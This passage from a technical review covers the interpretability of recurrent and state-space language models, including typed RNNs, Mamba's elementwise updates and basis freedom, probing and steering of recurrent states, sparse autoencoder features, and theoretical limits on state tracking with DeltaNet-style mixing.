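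Recent research on transformers gives more reason for optimism about interpreting single neurons, though it concerns neurons in feedforward layers, which compute their values afresh at each position in the text, and not the units of a recurrent hidden state. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. It describes neurons that grow by related steps during training, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Part 2* reports that further training on a narrow task reuses functions that neurons already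 had. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model increased its error measure by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

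## Architectures that limit mixing, and what they give up

A designer can also choose an architecture that prevents mixing regardless of the weights training produces. Balduzzi and Ghifary distrusted mixing because of their type argument, and designed elementwise versions of the plain recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU.

### Units that average one input feature

The simplest of these strongly-typed networks is the T-RNN:

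$$z_t = W x_t, \qquad f_t = \sigma(V x_t + b), \qquad h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t$$

Here $V$ multiplies the input, not the old state. The gate $f_t$ and the new content $z_t$ depend only on the current input, so no unit's old value affects any other unit. Balduzzi and Ghifary prove that each unit is a weighted average of one input feature over past steps. For unit $j$,

$$h_t^j = \sum_{s=1}^{t} p_s^j\, z_s^j, \qquad p_s^j = (1 - f_s^j) \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} f_r^j$$

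The table follows one unit over three steps.

| Step | Feature $z$ | Gate $f$ | New state | Weight in the state at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.5 |

The final state is 0.45 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.35. The weights add up to 1 because the first gate is 0. A real gate never reaches 0, so a little weight stays on the initial state.

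In a one-layer T-RNN that reads words, two numbers per word completely describe a unit: the word's score $z$ and the share of the old average that the word leaves in place. This description holds at every step, so the unit passes the persistence test by construction. The unit may still represent a mixture of features, because the input weights can send several to it, as in the running-total networks.

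The typed LSTM and GRU follow the same principle. Their gates and candidates use the previous input $x_{t-1}$ where the ordinary versions use the previous hidden state.

### How well the typed networks performed

Balduzzi and Ghifary compared how well the networks predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The table shows test perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. The medium networks used dropout and the small ones did not.

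| Network | Ordinary | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, small | 432.0 | 169.3 |
| LSTM, small | 117.3 | 200.4 |
| GRU, small | 173.3 | 195.8 |
| LSTM, medium, two layers | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| LSTM, medium, three layers | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| GRU, medium | 93.4 | 113.9 |

The typed GRU did worse at both sizes, and the small typed LSTM did much worse. The small typed LSTM overfitted, since it had fitted its training text better than the ordinary one (28.2 against 36.7), and Balduzzi and Ghifary suggest that typed networks need more regularisation. The typed network's large win over the plain one means little, because the plain network had hardly learned even its training text. Every figure comes from a single run, and the 82.7 for the ordinary LSTM comes from an earlier paper.

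In a second experiment, on predicting characters in *War and Peace*, all three of the larger typed networks had a higher test loss than their ordinary counterparts with one layer, but a slightly lower one with three. The plain network's loss was 1.274 with one layer and 1.273 with three, while the T-RNN's was 1.398 with one and 1.266 with three. This may be because the weights between layers mix units, so extra layers supply some of the interaction that the typed recurrence leaves out.

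Balduzzi and Ghifary measured loss, gradients and speed, but did not test interpretability. Their claim that the features are more interpretable rests on the theorem. They did not look for a quotation unit in a typed network or compare the network's units with those of an ordinary one.

### Elementwise updates in Mamba

Elementwise recurrence has since become common for a different reason, training speed. State-space models are recurrent networks whose update is linear in the old state, and recent versions often keep that update elementwise. Two successive updates $h \mapsto a_1 h + b_1$ and $h \mapsto a_2 h + b_2$ combine into one, $h \mapsto a_2 a_1 h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in parallel, then combine the results, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ were dense matrices, each combination would require a matrix multiplication.

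Mamba, a state-space language model from 2023, has many channels, each with its own small state vector of $N$ numbers. Channel $d$ follows the rule

$$h_t^d = \exp(\Delta_t^d A^d) \odot h_{t-1}^d + \Delta_t^d\, \hat x_t^d\, B_t, \qquad y_t^d = C_t \cdot h_t^d$$

The entries of $A^d$ are negative, so each number in the state decays at its own rate, and the step size $\Delta_t^d$ sets how far it decays at step $t$. All channels share $B_t$, which determines where new content goes, and $C_t$, which determines what the layer reads out. Like the gates of the T-RNN, $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the layer's current input, not its previous state.

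### Arbitrary axes without mixing

An elementwise update does not by itself make the axes special. Suppose that all $N$ numbers in a channel decay by the same factor $a_t$:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t B_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

The change of basis used earlier for linear networks, $h = T\tilde h$ with any invertible $T$, gives

$$\tilde h_t = a_t \tilde h_{t-1} + x_t\, T^{-1} B_t, \qquad y_t = (T^\top C_t) \cdot \tilde h_t$$

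Because $a_t$ is a single number, $T^{-1}$ and $T$ cancel around it, so the new state is also free of mixing. The network computes the same outputs. If linear maps produce $B_t$ and $C_t$, they can absorb $T^{-1}$ and $T^\top$.

A state of two numbers can store 3 under a key $A$ and 5 under a key $B$. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state is (3, 5), and each unit holds one item. With the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), the state is (5.4, −2.2), and each unit mixes both items. In both cases, the dot products of the state with its keys are 3 and 5. If both numbers in each state then decay by the same factor, the dot products remain the same across the two cases.

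The two networks are no longer equivalent if the two numbers decay at different rates. With decay factors of 0.9 for the first number and 0.5 for the second, the first network returns 2.7 and 2.5 after one step, while the second network returns 3.2 and 3.8. When all the rates differ, $T$ can only reorder and rescale the axes. The same restriction applies with the forget gate of an LSTM.

Applying an activation function to $B_t$ and $C_t$ also removes the freedom to change the basis of the state vector. Mamba uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that computes $x\,\sigma(x)$. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives equations in which SiLU acts on $\hat x_t$ before the linear maps that produce $B_t$ and $C_t$, so those maps can still absorb a change of basis. In Mamba-2, which has only one decay rate per head (a group of channels), the published code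 applies SiLU after the projections. A general change of basis $T$ does not commute with SiLU, so the projections cannot absorb it. They cannot absorb even sign flips or rescaling, because SiLU treats positive and negative values, and large and small ones, differently.

| Model | Decay rates within a state vector | SiLU after the projections to $B_t$ and $C_t$ | Allowed changes of basis |
|---|---|---|---|
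| Simplified linear Mamba | Equal | No | Any invertible matrix |
| Mamba | Normally different | No | Reordering and rescaling |
| Mamba-2 | Equal | Yes | Reordering |

These results concern the $N$ numbers within a channel. The channel axes are special in both versions of Mamba, because SiLU and a multiplicative gate act on each channel separately. If Mamba's decay rates are almost equal, the axes within a channel are only weakly special, since rotating them barely changes the outputs.

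### A state that stores a table

Koren and colleagues found a trained state that looks meaningless entry by entry and yet has a simple content. They trained small Mamba models on associative recall, in which a sequence lists pairs of keys and values and later asks for the value that belongs to a key. Most of their analysis uses a simplified Mamba without decay, gates or activation functions, whose state matrix follows

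$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \hat x_t B_t^\top, \qquad \hat y_t = h_t C_t$$

The model first uses a short convolution to combine each token with the one before it. At a value token, $B_t$ therefore encodes the preceding key, and the layer adds the product of value and key to the state. When the key appears again, $C_t$ matches it and retrieves the value. With one dimension per token, the state would be a table with a 1 for every stored pair. The trained model compresses this table by giving tokens overlapping, nearly perpendicular vectors, a form of superposition.

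The compressed state looks random, but Koren and colleagues recovered the table by multiplying the state on both sides by matrices built from the model's weights, which map it back to the vocabulary. Because the model allows many equivalent changes of basis, they compared the trained model with their hand-designed solution using products of weights that stay the same under those changes. These products matched the predicted structure almost exactly. Recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

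They also derived how much such a state can hold. For $N_f$ pairs and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the probability of correct recall is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $D$ is the embedding size and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens, $N = 16$ and $D = 64$, this gives about 97%. The compressed table then has 1,024 entries, whereas the full one would have about a million. The full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers adjusted one constant, but they verified the circuit itself only in the linear version.

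### Probing and steering the state

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tried to read the state directly. They took the final state of a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters, averaged the 16 numbers in each channel, and trained a small classifier on the result to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The classifier labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. The state vectors of different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, and they conclude that the classifier received an almost constant input.

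The same averaged state did contain useful information, since it supported 79.0% accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 84.4% for an average of the layer's outputs. Vectors with a cosine close to 1 can also differ in useful ways. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but their second entries distinguish them.

The averaging is a more serious problem. Mamba reads its state with $C_t$, and rescaling or flipping any of the 16 axes need not change the model's outputs, so the average has no fixed meaning. In the example with two keys, the average is 4 for the state (3, 5) and 1.6 for the equivalent state (5.4, −2.2). The failed probe therefore shows that the average lacks grammatical information in a usable form, but it doesn't show what the full state contains.

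Interventions on directions have worked better. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) averaged the recurrent state over prompts that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average over prompts that did not, and added the result to the state. This changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV-v5, another recurrent language model. Adding half the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" once, at the end of the prompt, made RWKV-v5 tell a story about a dog in French. Steering both the state and the activations between layers had less effect than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because changing the activations already alters the state.

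Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered models using what they call subspaces. They identified 668 subspaces in one layer of a Mamba model with 768 dimensions and set each to zero in turn, so each subspace appears to be a single coordinate. They then multiplied the values of 435 of them by five and 155 by two. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this kind of steering improved results by 8.27% on average.

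This is weak evidence for meaningful units, because the intervention amplifies 590 of 768 coordinates without labeling any of them. The comparison with other choices of coordinates is also hard to interpret. On an instruction-following benchmark, amplifying the chosen coordinates left the model's score unchanged at 72.5%, while amplifying random ones lowered it to 67.0% and amplifying high-variance ones lowered it to 33.5%. However, Sunku Mohan and colleagues elsewhere report a 17.5% gain on the same benchmark.

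### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can learn features along any direction, so they don't depend on the axes. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained one on a Mamba model and compared its 12,288 features with those of a small transformer, Pythia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens, measuring similarity as the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if this ratio exceeded 0.35, and 99.98% of the features met that threshold.

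That threshold is low, and the highest ratio was only 0.41. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would reach 0.38 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. They also took activations from the vector passed between layers, so the result does not describe the recurrent state.

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) studied the state itself, in models where each token adds a matrix to it. He trained a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same form as these additions. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, one feature was active at punctuation next to list numbers and another on pieces of newly introduced names. He then replaced the model's own addition with the matching feature. This disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the addition did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, and at 88.1% of positions in a Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters.

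The features therefore capture part of what the model writes, but the list of features is not unique. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random seeds, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared in nearly the same form, although the number of each broad kind was similar. In a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the replacement test did no better than chance.

### When order matters

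Elementwise updates also limit what a network can compute. For example, if a text opens and closes quotations with the same straight mark, the network must switch its state between outside and inside at every mark. The LSTM's quotation unit described earlier can do this, but Mamba's decay factors are all positive. If each mark halves a unit's distance to 1, a unit that starts at −1 passes through 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so its value is soon nearly the same after odd and even counts. A factor of −1 would instead flip the unit's sign at each mark.

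*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Yash Sarrof and colleagues that models like Mamba cannot track whether a count is odd or even over arbitrary lengths at finite precision. Mamba can still track whether it is inside a quotation if the opening and closing marks differ, because each mark then sets the unit to a fixed value.

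Negative factors are not enough when the order of the inputs matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, but reversing the order of the swaps gives CAB. A program that repeatedly exchanges the values of three variables poses the same problem. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) notes that three is the smallest number of objects for which the order of rearrangements matters.

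If each swap only multiplies every unit by a factor, both orders lead to the same state, because $a_1 a_2 = a_2 a_1$. Real models also add a term, so each unit follows $h \mapsto a h + b$, and the resulting state can depend on the order of the updates. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the added term does not help a single layer at finite precision, even with complex numbers and an arbitrarily powerful readout.

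The first step of the proof is that a unit is useless for tracking the order of swapped objects if any input makes it shrink, grow or drift. The remaining units can only rotate around a centre. If two inputs rotate the same unit around different centres, some combination of them moves the unit by a fixed amount. For example, let one swap be $h \mapsto -h$, a half-turn around 0, and the other $h \mapsto 2 - h$, a half-turn around 1. Applying the first and then the second adds 2 to $h$. Performing this pair of swaps three times restores the objects to their original order but moves the unit by 6, and with enough repetitions the unit will exceed any fixed range. All rotations of a unit must therefore share a centre, and rotations around the same centre give the same result in either order.

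### A second layer

Two elementwise layers are enough to track the order of three objects as they are swapped. The first layer holds a sign that every swap reverses, and the second holds an angle. Swapping the first two objects leaves the angle unchanged, while swapping the last two turns it by 120 degrees. The turn is forwards if the sign after the swap is positive and backwards if it is negative.

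| Swaps so far | Order | Sign | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ABC | + | 0° |
| First two | BAC | − | 0° |
| First two, then last two | BCA | + | 120° |
| Last two | ACB | − | −120° |
| Last two, then first two | CAB | + | −120° |

Units within a layer do not affect each other, but the first layer controls how the second one turns. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that $k$ layers can track a system if and only if it splits into a chain of $k$ parts, with order not mattering within each part. Rearrangements of five objects cannot be split this way, so no number of elementwise layers can track them at finite precision.

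Trained networks fell short of what the theory allows. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequences on which the best single-layer run stayed above 90% accuracy. "Negative Mamba" allows factors down to −1. AUSSM, a 2025 design, has complex factors of magnitude 1, which rotate a unit without shrinking it.

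| Task | Mamba | Negative Mamba | AUSSM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even count | Failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition modulo 24 | Failed | Failed | 260 | 1,000 |
| Order of three objects | Failed | Failed | Failed | 1,000 |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A second layer did not help AUSSM track three objects, although a solution exists. When training started close to that solution, the network learned it and handled sequences at least four times as long as those in training, so the difficulty is in finding the solution. The plain network also failed to track five objects, although its mixing should allow it to. Being able to represent a solution therefore does not guarantee that training will find it.

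### The complexity assumption

An earlier result about tracking five objects relies on an unproved assumption. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute to William Merrill and colleagues (2024) a proof that models with real elementwise updates stay within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and threshold gates. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, these models cannot solve the problem for all input lengths, but *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still treats that separation as a conjecture.

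The theorems of Shakerinava and colleagues don't need that assumption, but they apply only to elementwise models at finite precision. The complexity argument doesn't apply to rearrangements of three objects, because these split into two parts where order doesn't matter.

These results are all compatible with good performance on sequences of moderate length, but they affect how a network can implement a mechanism like the one Lakretz and colleagues found, in which unit 1150 protects the stored grammatical number. In Mamba, such a unit would have to be in an earlier layer than the units it protects.

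### Models that bring mixing back

Several recent designs restore some mixing while keeping the update linear in the old state. AUSSM restores the least. Each of its complex units is a pair of real numbers that rotate into each other, like the two units under the matrix $R$. The pair keeps its identity over time, but rotating its two axes by any fixed angle and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change what the network computes, so neither number has a special meaning of its own.

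DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet mix more. Young gives the latter's update as

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

where $S_t$ is the state matrix, $k_t$ a key of length 1, $v_t$ a value, and $\alpha_t$ a forget gate. With $\beta_t = 1$, the first term erases whatever the state held under the key, and the second writes the new value in its place. A key usually has several nonzero entries, so this erasure mixes the rows of the state.

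With $\beta_t = 2$, the same matrix is a reflection. For three units and the key $k = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$,

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the first two units and leaves the third alone. A single layer can therefore track three objects by storing one object in each unit and swapping the units whenever the objects swap. Unit 1 then always holds the object in first place. In this code, mixing gives every unit a simple and permanent meaning, whereas the elementwise solution needs two layers and stores a sign and an angle.

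Standard DeltaNet keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so its transition matrix cannot be a reflection. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended the range in 2025, which improved results on distinguishing odd from even counts and on practical tasks. DeltaProduct, also from 2025, applies several such matrices per token, so a single input can trigger a rotation or a longer rearrangement. This requires extra multiplication of non-diagonal matrices. Cai and colleagues (2026) use nonlinear networks whose units mix only within small groups.

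The DeltaNet update works equally well with the readable code, in which each object has its own unit, and with rotations of that code. Rotating all keys and queries together leaves the outputs unchanged, but the objects no longer have one unit each. The published code of Gated DeltaNet applies SiLU to keys and queries, which removes this freedom to rotate them for the same reason as in Mamba-2.

Young's measurements do not suggest that states are easier to decompose in models with elementwise updates. The median cosine similarity between a learned feature and the closest addition the model made to its state was 0.26 in a Gated DeltaNet layer, 0.18 in RWKV-7 and 0.06 in Mamba-2, the only one of the three with an elementwise update. Young attributes the ranking to the form of the additions, since Gated DeltaNet adds the product of two vectors at each step. But Mamba also adds such a product,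 according to Koren and colleagues' equations, so the form of the additions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The similarity also fell to 0.09 in the largest Qwen3.5 model he tested, which has the same update rule as the smallest.
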